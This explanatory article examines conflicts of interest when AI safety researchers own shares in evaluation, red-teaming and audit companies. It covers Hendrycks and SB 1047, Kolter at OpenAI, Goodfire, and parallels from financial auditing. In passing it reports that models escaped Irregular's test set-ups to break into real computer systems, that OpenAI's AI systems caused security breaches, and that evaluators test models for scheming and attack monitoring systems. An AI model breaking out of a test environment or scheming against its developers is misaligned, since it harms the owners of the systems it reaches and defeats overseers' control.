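# Financial stakes of AI safety researchers in evaluation and audit companies

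## What evaluation companies sell and how researchers come to own shares in them

AI evaluators are organisations that test, attack, monitor or audit AI systems built by somebody else. The companies that build the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called developers. Some evaluators are nonprofits funded by donations. Others are companies with outside investors, and researchers from universities or AI laboratories founded several of these. These founders often keep publishing about how AI systems fail, and some advise governments or speak in public about which dangers deserve attention. They may also own part of a business whose sales grow when customers take those dangers seriously.

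Critics ask whether owning shares in a testing company leads scientists to focus on the flaws its product can find and neglect others. Defenders reply that companies bring safety research money and staff it would otherwise lack. Others think shares matter less than donors, access to developers' models and the hope of a job at a developer. Much of the relevant evidence comes from older fields where the same question arose, chiefly medicine, university spin-off companies and financial auditing.

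### The services and their buyers

Evaluation in the narrow sense means measuring what a model can do and how it tends to behave. The nonprofit METR measures what AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) can do, from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. Irregular, an Israeli company, tests whether attackers could misuse a model and how well the model itself withstands attack, according to SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*. Arena, until recently called LMArena, asks members of the public to compare two anonymous answers to the same question and choose the better one. It has collected more than 10 million of these comparisons, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), and it sells developers and businesses detailed analyses of how their models perform.

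Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before others do. Gray Swan, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, sells an automated attacker called Shade, which customers run against their models and agents before release. The company runs a standing competition, also called Arena, in which more than 15,000 people try to break AI models. According to the company's funding announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), the competition has produced over a million recorded attacks, which Gray Swan uses to train its products.

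Monitoring starts once a system is in use. Gray Swan's product, Cygnal, lets customers write their own rules for an AI agent and blocks behaviour that breaks them. Apollo Research, which became known for testing whether models scheme against their developers, is building similar tools for agents that write code.

An audit is a check of a developer's systems, practices or claims against a stated standard. The nearest examples so far are reviews of documents and safeguards. In March 2026 METR published an outside review of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. That month it also reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and had found several new weaknesses. Krywko noted in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that there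 is no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit. AI auditors therefore rely more on their own judgement about what to examine and how serious a finding is than accountants do when they check a company's books against written rules. This makes it easier for an outside interest to influence an auditor's conclusions.

Developers are the most visible buyers. Gray Swan names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its users, and Alice, another red-teaming company, works for Anthropic, Google and Cohere (Dina, 2026, in *Schwartz*). Businesses that use other companies' models are a second and potentially much larger market, since there are few frontier developers and many firms that run a chatbot or coding agent. Governments are also buyers. METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI, on assessing the risk of losing control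 of AI systems. Irregular has government clients as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*.

### Why demand grew in 2025 and 2026

Arena's revenue gives the clearest measure of the growth. The company launched its first paid service in September 2025. By December sales were running at $30 million a year, and by June 2026 at $100 million. Its customers pay for what they use, so the figure could fall as quickly as it rose. Investors have responded to the demand. Between late May and early September 2026, Gray Swan raised $40 million and Alice raised $140 million. Arghire (2026) reports in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* that HiddenLayer, which protects AI systems while businesses are running them, raised $100 million in the same period.

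Demand for outside evaluation has grown partly because businesses began to give AI agents access to their data and permission to act on it. An agent that reads outside text can be tricked into following instructions hidden in that text, an attack known as prompt injection. Businesses also want to know which of dozens of models to trust, and vendors' claims and standard benchmarks are a poor guide to how a model will do in daily use, as The Next Web (2026) observed in a January article on Arena's funding. Meanwhile, developers started to report outside tests in their system cards, the documents they publish alongside a new model. Gray Swan counts 11 recent cards that cite its work.

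On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI capabilities. To make a slowdown verifiable, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI developers, with access comparable to that of the developers' own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. If governments or developers adopt the plan, evaluators will perform something close to a public function.

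Most descriptions of this market come from companies that are selling into it or raising money for it, so they have good reason to make it sound large. Some say openly that they want to enlarge it. When Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was turning from a nonprofit project into a company, it predicted that frontier AI safety would become a large market and added, "We actively intend to build out and shape this market." A company can do that by making better safety tools, but also by persuading people that they need such tools, and research on AI risk can help persuade them.

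### How a researcher gets a stake

The simplest way for researchers to get shares in a company is to found it. Founders divide the first shares among themselves at a price near zero, because the company has little to sell yet. Arena, for example, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Two postdoctoral researchers there, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, founded the company with Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who had advised the project, and incorporated it in April 2025.

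Researchers who join later usually receive options. An option is the right to buy a share at a price fixed on the day of the grant. It normally vests, meaning that the holder earns it gradually by staying at the company. Suppose an evaluator grants a researcher options on 40,000 shares at $1 each, vesting evenly over four years. After two years she may buy 20,000 of them. If a share is then worth $6, her gain is 20,000 × ($6 − $1), or $100,000. If it is worth 80 cents, she doesn't buy and loses no money. Option holders therefore gain when the share price rises but don't lose as much when it falls.

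Outside advisers may get shares or options instead of a fee, often a fraction of one per cent of the company. Readers can easily miss these holdings because papers list an adviser's main post, which is elsewhere.

A professor can profit from a company without owning shares in it directly. Universities commonly own the inventions of their staff, and may license them to a spin-off company in return for fees, royalties or shares, then pass part of the proceeds to the inventor. Universities also invest in companies. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the University of California's asset management arm co-led Arena's funding round of January 2026, so the university system where the project began now has a financial interest in the company.

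A nonprofit can't issue shares, but it can transfer its work to a company that can. Apollo Research did this in 2026. It hired an outside firm to value the nonprofit's intellectual property, and the new company bought the property at that value. The payment compensates the nonprofit for its past work, while any later earnings from that work go to the company's shareholders.

A stake may exist only on paper for years. Shares in a private company have no public market, so holders can usually sell only when another company buys the evaluator, investors in a later funding round buy some of the existing shares, or the company lists on a stock exchange. A funding round changes the paper value even if nobody sells. Investors valued Arena at $1.7 billion in January 2026 and at $3.1 billion in October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). A holder of one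 per cent in January had a stake worth $17 million on paper. If the October valuation includes the $200 million of new money, the older shareholders together own $2.9 billion of the company, and the same holding is worth $29 million. Both figures somewhat overstate the stake's value, because investors generally buy a class of share that entitles them to get their money back first, which makes an ordinary share worth less than the headline price implies. Still, the holder gained perhaps $12 million on paper in nine months because investors came to expect more spending on evaluation.

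### What a conflict of interest is

The most useful definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, which advised the government and the profession, defined it as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement or actions regarding a primary one. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* presents the committee's full framework. The primary interest is what the profession exists to serve. In medicine, that is the welfare of patients, the integrity of research and the quality of teaching. For someone who studies AI risk, it would be an accurate account of which dangers are serious and how well the defences work. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends.

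The committee considered secondary interests legitimate within limits and harmful only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to count than ambition, and so easier to regulate fairly, but the committee did not claim that money corrupts more. People can be influenced without realizing it, and the committee cited social science research suggesting that even small gifts may sway decisions.

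A conflict of interest exists whether or not it influences the researcher. The committee called finding one "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional". Researchers who hear the phrase as an accusation often answer that they would never let money affect their work, or invite critics to judge the work itself. To the first answer, the committee replied that outsiders can rarely establish a person's motives and that a serious attempt would be intrusive. To the second, it replied that most people who rely on a finding cannot check it, and those who can may not manage to do so until the damage is done. Many professional decisions are also close calls with respectable reasons on each side, so readers have little to go on except trust in the person who made them. AI safety researchers often face such a call when they judge whether a newly found way to trick a chatbot is a curiosity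 or an emergency.

The size of a financial stake still matters. The *Position statement on the role of healthcare professionals, patient organizations and industry*, which applies the committee's framework to European networks of specialist hospitals, assumes that undue influence becomes more likely as the secondary interest grows. It considers shares and share options in a drug company a great risk because good trial results may directly enrich the doctor who holds them. An AI researcher with a founder's stake in a testing company is in a comparable position, though any single paper is much less directly linked to the share price than a drug trial is.

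### A stake in the evaluator and a stake in the developer

Two different holdings can put an AI safety researcher in this situation, and arguments about the subject often run them together.

A stake in an evaluator is a financial interest in the company that sells the testing. For example, a professor who co-founded a red-teaming company might publish a paper on a new way to hijack AI agents. The paper may be entirely right, but the professor still gains if it brings in customers. Gray Swan makes this connection openly in its funding announcement. It credits its founders, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, with "the research that proved" the attacks businesses now face "were inevitable", and presents itself as the way to close the gap between that research and the defences on sale.

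A tester at an outside evaluator may own shares in the developer whose model she is testing, because she used to work there and kept the shares she earned. If she helps judge whether the developer's next model is safe to release, she could lose money if her findings delay it.

The two holdings tend to create different incentives. The tester has a reason to play risks down, while the professor has a reason to play up the risks that a product can address. The professor's incentives are mixed, though, because his company's customers are often the developers themselves, who may dislike alarming reports about their own models. A ban on owning shares in the company under test would remove the tester's conflict of interest but not the professor's.

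Shares in an evaluator also give the holder an interest in how the evaluator's mistakes are disclosed. In August 2026 it emerged that faulty test set-ups at Irregular had allowed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to reach the open internet and break into real computer systems. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked the company whether the same flaw had affected other clients. Irregular replied that its investigation was continuing and that it could not give more details. Companies under investigation commonly answer this way, and the reply is no sign that owners' interests shaped it. But the public's interest in knowing whether other clients were affected could easily diverge from the owners' interest in the firm's reputation.

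### The evaluators in late 2026

Researchers can own shares in an evaluation company only if its legal form allows it to issue them. Ordinary companies can, and so can public benefit corporations, which are US for-profit companies whose charters commit them to a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Apollo Research chose this form and reserved board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. Goodfire, which builds tools for looking inside models and correcting their behaviour, is also a public benefit corporation, according to its press release on Venture Capital Access Online. It announced a valuation of $1.25 billion in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Irregular's valuation is less certain because it comes from an unnamed source close to the deal, cited in Brandom's (2025) TechCrunch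 report, *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models*.

| Evaluator | Legal form | Funding or valuation | Main customers or partners | Researcher-founders or leaders | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena (formerly LMArena) | Company | $200 million raised at $3.1 billion, October 2026 | Developers and businesses | Anastasios Angelopoulos, Wei-Lin Chiang, Ion Stoica (UC Berkeley) | *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*; The Next Web |
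| Goodfire | Public benefit corporation | $150 million raised at $1.25 billion, February 2026 | Microsoft, Mayo Clinic, Arc Institute | Tom McGrath (formerly Google DeepMind) | Goodfire; Venture Capital Access Online |
| Irregular | Company | $80 million raised, reportedly at $450 million, September 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, governments | Dan Lahav, Omer Nevo | Brandom; CTech; Martin |
| Alice | Company | $140 million raised, valuation disputed, August 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Cohere | Noam Schwartz (chief executive) | Dina |
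| Gray Swan | Company | $40 million raised, May 2026 | Over 20, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta | Zico Kolter, Matt Fredrikson (Carnegie Mellon) | Link |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation since 2026 | Seed round, plus some philanthropy | Frontier developers and companies using AI agents | Marius Hobbhahn (chief executive) | Apollo Research |
| METR | Nonprofit | Donations and a small European AI Office contract | Has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon | No shares to own | METR |
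| Transluce | Nonprofit | No share valuation | Publishes research on frontier models | Jacob Steinhardt (UC Berkeley); no shares to own | Krywko |

Staff of the two nonprofits cannot hold a stake in their own employer, but nonprofit status does not stop them from owning shares in a developer. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports on companies. It takes no money from AI companies, but it accepts large amounts of free use of their models.

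## Three cases that made the question concrete

In July 2024, a dispute over a California bill made researchers' shares in testing companies a political issue. The bill would have required some AI developers to hire outside auditors, and one of the people who helped draft it had a stake in Gray Swan, a red-teaming company. Two weeks after Gray Swan announced that he would give up the stake, another Gray Swan founder joined OpenAI's board. In the most recent case, in November 2026, OpenAI brought in an evaluator that had taken money from its rival Anthropic.

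### Dan Hendrycks and California's SB 1047

Dan Hendrycks founded and directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns that AI could cause human extinction. In 2024 its lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that helps write the bill and argues for it. Hendrycks himself played a big part in the drafting, according to *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024).

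The final version of the bill applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A developer of such a model would have had to write a safety plan, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it was obeying the law and report any breaches. A developer that expects an audit needs evidence to show the auditor, so a rule like this can bring business to companies that sell tests as well as to auditors, even though the bill did not require developers to buy any particular product.

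Gray Swan launched publicly on 16 July 2024. Three days later, the news site Pirate Wires (2024) reported that Hendrycks had co-founded it and said he could have a significant conflict of interest. It said Gray Swan's compliance products looked suited to producing the data auditors would need under the bill. It also quoted the lobbying arm's senior policy counsel, who said the Center had set up the arm "partially" because Wiener had contacted the Center.

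In July 2024, the accusation concerned a gain that might never happen. California would have to enact the bill, developers would have to spend more on testing as a result, and Gray Swan would have to win some of that spending. Hendrycks's shares would then be worth more because of a law he had helped write. This was plausible enough to count as a conflict of interest, which does not require proof of a gain.

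Gray Swan (2024) replied on 25 July. The company took no position on the bill and wrote that it was not, and would not become, an AI compliance auditing company. It said that it would not design its products to meet the bill's auditing requirements and that its business model did not depend on the bill. It also argued that it was working on a different part of the problem, because it wanted to serve AI developers of every size.

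This reply addressed a narrower charge than the one Pirate Wires had made. A company can refuse to act as an auditor and still sell test results that a developer later gives to an auditor, and a product can be useful in an audit even if it wasn't designed for one. The point about serving developers of every size is true, but it doesn't remove the overlap either. Two years later, Gray Swan was advertising its work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the kind of developers the bill was aimed at.

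Gray Swan's reply also said that Hendrycks had decided to divest his entire stake to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict", and would stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. Accounts of his earlier role differ. Pirate Wires called him a co-founder, Goldman called him an investor, and Gray Swan called him one of its advisers, in a statement whose title referred to "our founding team".

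Neither Gray Swan nor Goldman put a value on the stake. The figure of about $20 million that has circulated refers to shares in xAI that Hendrycks has said he turned down. He also advises xAI, an AI company founded by Elon Musk. The Gray Swan stake was worth far less. Gray Swan did not specify whether Hendrycks would sell his shares, give them away or return them to the company. This matters a little because a seller keeps any value that the prospect of a new law has already added to the price.

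Hendrycks took the same approach to later roles. In November 2024 he became an adviser to Scale AI, a company that labels training data and had worked with him on evaluating models. He told Goldman that he had no equity in Scale AI and that the job paid $12 a year, compared with $1 a year at xAI.

The California legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. The audit requirement never took effect, so its impact on Gray Swan's sales is unknown. *Defining The Frontier of AI Security*, published by Madrona, one of the two firms that led Gray Swan's 2026 funding round, reports that the company's annual recurring revenue grew more than tenfold over two quarters. An investor has reason to choose a flattering figure, and a small company can grow tenfold from very little. Still, growth without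 the audit requirement supports Gray Swan's claim that its business did not need the bill. It also suggests that Hendrycks gave up a stake that would have become more valuable.

When he had to choose between the shares and his freedom to argue for the bill without this objection, he gave up the shares, which is some evidence that he did not back the bill to enrich himself. It is weaker evidence about the months before, when the stake could have influenced him without his noticing. He also kept non-financial ties to the company, and an unpaid adviser may still want his colleagues' company to succeed.

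### Zico Kolter at Gray Swan and OpenAI

Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, co-founded Gray Swan and is its chief technical adviser. On 8 August 2024 OpenAI appointed him to its board and to the board's Safety and Security Committee. In its announcement, OpenAI (2024) praised his team's 2023 work on automated methods for bypassing language models' safeguards. Gray Swan's business grew out of the same research, so the company was selling the same expertise that OpenAI wanted on its board.

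OpenAI mentioned his advisory post at Gray Swan in the announcement, but not that he had co-founded the company. It also did not say whether he owned shares in Gray Swan or would recuse himself from decisions that affected it.

The committee at first included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He left later in 2024, and Kolter became its chair. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), an Associated Press article, reported that by November 2025 the committee had four members and the authority to halt the release of new AI systems that it found unsafe. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until certain protections were in place. He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

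His position had become more important a few days earlier, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed to let OpenAI adopt a new corporate structure that made it easier to raise capital and earn profits. In return, OpenAI promised to put safety and security decisions ahead of financial considerations. Kolter sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls the new company. He isn't on the company's own board, but the California agreement lets him attend all of that board's meetings as an observer. According to O'Brien, he is the only person named in the lengthy agreement apart from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

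Gray Swan lists OpenAI among its users, and Madrona, one of its backers, says the company is deployed inside OpenAI, Amazon, Google DeepMind and others. RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure* includes OpenAI among the developers whose system cards name Gray Swan as a security evaluator. None of these accounts gives the terms, so OpenAI might be a large paying customer or a small one, and some of the use might consist of entering models in Gray Swan's public attack competition.

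Whether Kolter owns shares in Gray Swan is less clear. Founders normally do, but Hendrycks kept an advisory role at the same company after agreeing to give up his whole stake, so a founder's title isn't proof of ownership. Datadog's *Zico Kolter*, a speaker's biography from 2025, lists his OpenAI and Gray Swan posts without mentioning equity. O'Brien's profile covers his career and his duties at OpenAI but doesn't mention Gray Swan.

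If he does own shares, a conflict could arise in the committee's ordinary business. Suppose Gray Swan breaks through a new OpenAI model's defences several times in attacks before its release, and the committee has to decide whether the results justify a delay. Its chair would be judging the work of a company he partly owned. Asking for another round of attacks might bring Gray Swan more work, while delaying the release might annoy one of its best-known customers. The shares could make him too strict or too lenient. Outsiders can check a researcher's papers for bias, but they couldn't tell which way he leaned because the committee does not publish its deliberations.

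The usual remedy would be recusal, or stepping out of a particular decision. Kolter could leave the room when the committee discusses Gray Swan's contract or its test results. A broader recusal, from every question about attacks on models, would deprive the committee of the knowledge OpenAI chose him for. When the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, its announcement noted that he would recuse himself because of his work as a senior technical adviser. The announcement of Kolter's appointment had no such note. Terms may exist in other documents, and a private agreement could work well, but the public couldn't check it.

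The committee is also part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a significant share of OpenAI's for-profit company and uses its resources for charity. A delayed release could reduce the value of that share. This financial interest is the Foundation's, not Kolter's, but it would remain even if he owned no shares himself.

Nathan Calvin, one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, is general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit that had co-sponsored SB 1047 alongside Hendrycks's group. He told O'Brien that Kolter had a suitable background and seemed a good choice. He worried more about whether the committee would get its own staff and whether OpenAI's directors would take their commitments seriously.

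### Goodfire, Anthropic and OpenAI

Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model as it produces an answer. In April 2025 it raised $50 million, less than a year after its founding. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on "our investment in Goodfire". Amodei called interpretability one of the best bets for making AI systems understandable and steerable.

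Anthropic's investment in Goodfire was its first direct investment in another company, according to Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think*. Menlo, which led the funding round, had already made an early investment in Goodfire through a fund it runs with Anthropic.

It is unclear whether Anthropic still holds its shares. When Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026, it did not name Anthropic among the investors, but its list ended with "and others". Even if Anthropic did not invest in that round, it may not have sold, since investors who sit out a later round generally keep their shares.

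OpenAI became interested in Goodfire in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's own AI systems caused security breaches inside and outside the lab. While OpenAI's staff investigated how this had happened, Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire. They considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down because it thought it could be more valuable in some other way.

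The Information published its report on 16 November 2026. The same day, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would work inside OpenAI, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Anthropic's and OpenAI's own announcements confirm that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025 and that OpenAI gave Goodfire inside access to its work in 2026.

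The four have different jobs. Apollo Research will test whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and will publish two reports. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind and set its own priorities within agreed limits. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of its findings, but they will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who can use them to make models safer. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI was getting the help but thought this looked a lot like contract work. A contractor usually wants to please the client, and here much of the result will stay with the client.

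*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 3 December 2026) discussed the investment and the assessment together. It criticized AEF-1, a set of conditions for independent evaluation drawn up by a group of evaluators. Bak-Coleman argued that if Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the arrangement. He did not claim that Anthropic had interfered, and he noted that the public announcements do not make clear whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

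Anthropic could benefit from Goodfire's position in two ways. It competes with OpenAI, so it might gain if Goodfire found something that embarrassed OpenAI or slowed it down. It might also learn something about how OpenAI trains its models if Goodfire's staff passed confidential details to investors. Either would require Anthropic to have some influence over Goodfire or access to its information, and a minority investor may have neither. Anthropic also invested 19 months before OpenAI announced the programme, which counts against the idea that it invested to gain access to the assessment.

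OpenAI had good reason to look into the risk of a leak or a hostile report, since it would be the first to suffer from either. Anthropic's investment in Goodfire was public, yet OpenAI still gave Goodfire access and even considered buying it. OpenAI's protocols for the programme also include provisions on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so it presumably thought the risk was manageable. The public has a different worry, that an evaluator might be too kind to OpenAI, and OpenAI has no reason to guard against that.

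Goodfire's shareholders, including any researchers on its staff who hold shares or options, have a motive to be lenient towards OpenAI, because a takeover by OpenAI could make their shares much more valuable. At a price of $5 billion, which OpenAI had considered paying, a one per cent holding would be worth $50 million, four times its paper value in February 2026. Goodfire's reported refusal suggests that its leaders did not simply want the quickest gain, but it might equally mean that they expected the company to be worth more later. OpenAI remains a client and a possible buyer.

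Critics of the programme have paid more attention to access than to ownership. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that the assessors had narrow assignments and no access to OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It will also redact confidential information before they publish. These limits would make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a cautious report from Goodfire reflected what Goodfire found, what OpenAI let it see, or what its owners preferred.

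### Where the cases differ

The accusations and worries in these cases are about conflicts of interest. No evidence so far shows that any of the holdings changed a finding, a release decision or the text of the bill.

| Case | Who held the stake | What could raise its value | Decision it might touch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks, 2024 | Hendrycks, in Gray Swan, before he divested | A law that led developers to buy more testing | What SB 1047 would require | Pirate Wires; Gray Swan; Goldman |
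| Kolter, from 2024 | Kolter, in Gray Swan, if he has shares | More work from OpenAI and other developers | Whether OpenAI must delay or change a release | OpenAI; O'Brien; Madrona |
| Goodfire, 2025 to 2026 | Anthropic, if it kept its shares, and Goodfire's other shareholders | Contracts with OpenAI or a takeover bid | What Goodfire reports about OpenAI's models | Goodfire; OpenAI; The Information |

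Hendrycks had the simplest problem. One person held the shares, the connection to the bill was easy to explain, and he could end the financial conflict by giving the shares up. Kolter could do the same if he has any, and would lose none of the expertise that OpenAI values. Goodfire's researchers could give up their own shares, but this would not solve their company's problem because they cannot make Anthropic sell its shares.

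The incentives also differ in direction. Hendrycks stood to gain if lawmakers took AI risks more seriously, the bias critics of safety researchers usually have in mind. Goodfire's shareholders have more to gain from keeping OpenAI satisfied, which gives them a reason to play risks down. All the personal holdings at issue are in evaluators, so a ban on owning shares in the developer under test would not have covered any of them.

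## The case that shares in an evaluator distort which risks are reported

Critics suspect that researchers who own shares in evaluators may exaggerate the dangers of AI in general, because worried people buy tests or pass laws requiring them. But they suspect the opposite bias too, that these researchers may be too lenient with the developers that hire their companies. The shares might also affect which risks the researchers study, how they measure those risks and which results they publish.

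With no proven case against an AI evaluator, critics argue mostly from neighbouring trades and from research on how auditors think.

### Overstated risks and convenient methods

A striking example comes from cybersecurity. In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker et al., 2025) reported that AI was driving 80% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Two of the paper's four authors were at MIT's business school, MIT Sloan, and the other two worked for the company Safe Security, one of them as its co-founder. Safe Security also funded the collaboration, according to Techzine's *Report on AI driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

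The paper uses records of 2,811 attacks from 2023 and 2024. It lists eight criminal groups that it identifies as AI users, and their attacks add up to exactly the 2,272 (81%) that it links to AI. The paper therefore counted every attack by these groups, whether or not the attack itself used AI. If a group had used AI only to polish a few scam emails, all of its attacks would still have counted. This method cannot support the claim that AI drove 80% of attacks.

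The paper also recommended defences, including AI-driven risk quantification, which estimates how much a company stands to lose from cyberattacks. For this it cited a post on Safe Security's website. Safe Security's *Business operations and technology leader Suja Chandrasekaran joins SAFE’s Board of Advisors* describes the company as a seller of cyber risk quantification, using algorithms "co-developed with MIT". The paper therefore both overstated a danger and recommended the kind of product its sponsor sold.

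Security researchers criticized the paper, including Kevin Beaumont, who said it was factually wrong and resembled marketing. MIT Sloan had withdrawn it by November 2025. Michael Siegel, the paper's lead author, replied that it was meant to draw attention to the growing use of AI in attacks and help companies prepare, and that a revised version was coming. Siegel is on Safe Security's Technical Advisory Board, but the company's list of members does not show whether they receive shares or pay.

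The error favoured the sponsor, and MIT's name helped it get press coverage, but this doesn't prove that money caused the mistake. Researchers with nothing to sell also miscount, and Safe Security does not test AI models. Similar claims are common in the security business. *Beyond the Hype*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, criticizes security marketers for announcing an AI-powered revolution in cybercrime, when new business models have changed what criminals do more than new technology has.

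A law requiring audits can create demand for them more reliably than an alarming statistic can. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law that will require large AI developers to undergo independent audits of catastrophic risks every year from 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). A bill in Congress would require an assessment every six months. Shareholders in companies that test for catastrophic risks would gain if other states passed similar laws, and publishing evidence of such risks is one way to persuade those states. Hendrycks ended a conflict of interest of this kind when he gave up his Gray Swan shares.

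### Going easy on clients

Financial auditing is the closest parallel for the opposite bias. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, pointed out that companies hire, pay and sometimes fire the auditors who check their accounts. The partners who run an accounting firm normally own it, so they have a stake in the evaluator, like the founders of an AI testing company.

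Auditing standards forbid partners to invest in the companies they audit. Bazerman and Lowenstein told US regulators in *The Challenge of Auditor Independence* that partners at PricewaterhouseCoopers had regularly broken this rule. But even if the partners had always followed it, they would still have owned a firm that needed to keep its clients.

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes how the need to keep clients' business can weaken an audit. Clients are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, so the auditor has a reason not to write one. Some firms offered cheap audits in the hope of selling the client more profitable services later. By 1999 the major accounting firms earned 66% of their revenue from services other than auditing, and a critical report could put that income at risk too.

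Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, had a group of experts to hold its auditors to high standards. The firm's leaders overruled the group's advice on Enron, which later collapsed in an accounting scandal. In an earlier case, Waste Management overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, and US regulators found that Andersen had conspired to hide accurate accounting data from the public.

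AI developers have at least as much power over their evaluators. They generally decide what outsiders may test, who does the testing, who pays and what the public gets to see, according to Kalkar and colleagues. An evaluator who wants another contract might agree to leave out an awkward test, or describe a serious failure as a limitation for future work. The pressure should be greatest on published reports, because a developer that hires a red-teaming company usually wants to hear about every weakness in private, so it can fix the problems before release, but has less reason to want them made public.

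The evidence from auditing is weaker than the scandals suggest. Moore and colleagues conceded that there was only indirect evidence that the power to hire and fire auditors made audits worse. Studies of whether large consulting fees biased auditors had reached conflicting results. Enron and Waste Management were severe audit failures, but two cases can't establish how often ownership or client pressure causes an audit to fail.

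### Favouring risks that a company can measure and sell

Tests for some AI risks are easier to sell than tests for others. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own safety rules. Testers can try a thousand of them, report how many worked, and sell another round once the developer has improved the model. Tests for prompt injection, in which hidden text hijacks an AI agent, are easy to sell for the same reasons, and a company can also sell a filter that blocks it. Gray Swan sells both tests and defences.

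It's much harder to build a business on evaluating harms that accumulate slowly or fall on people who aren't customers. Suppose an office gradually stops checking the advice it gets from a chatbot. No single answer is an obvious failure, and the evidence would be in work records and complaints that the office may never have collected. Kalkar and colleagues describe a similar difficulty at Michigan's unemployment agency, which used an algorithmic system built by an outside company and relied on that company for data. When the state's auditors asked for information about the system, the agency could not supply credible and complete data on time, which held back later audits.

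Evaluators may give developers good answers about attacks on models while neglecting how AI affects the people who live with it. Academics have a similar bias even without owning shares, because a clear success rate makes a paper easier to publish. An evaluator's need to find paying customers adds to this bias.

Laws that require audits do not necessarily correct the problem. In 2021 New York City required audits of AI tools used in hiring, but the law appears to have been too narrow to meaningfully change employers' behaviour, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). Auditors can earn fees from such a law even if it does little for job applicants.

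Critics disagree about which risks evaluators neglect. A researcher worried about AI systems escaping human control might complain that testing companies spend too much time on jailbreaks, while Kalkar and her colleagues complain that lawmakers concentrate on catastrophes and overlook everyday harms. Their argument may be right, but their affiliations raise the same question about interests. One affiliation is with Humane Intelligence, a public benefit corporation, and a law covering everyday uses of AI would enlarge the market for evaluators who specialise in them.

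### Keeping results private

An evaluator can also mislead people by choosing which results to publish. Arena, the company that ranks models by public vote, faced this accusation in April 2025. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that a few large developers had tested several unreleased versions of a model in private and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before its Llama 4 release.

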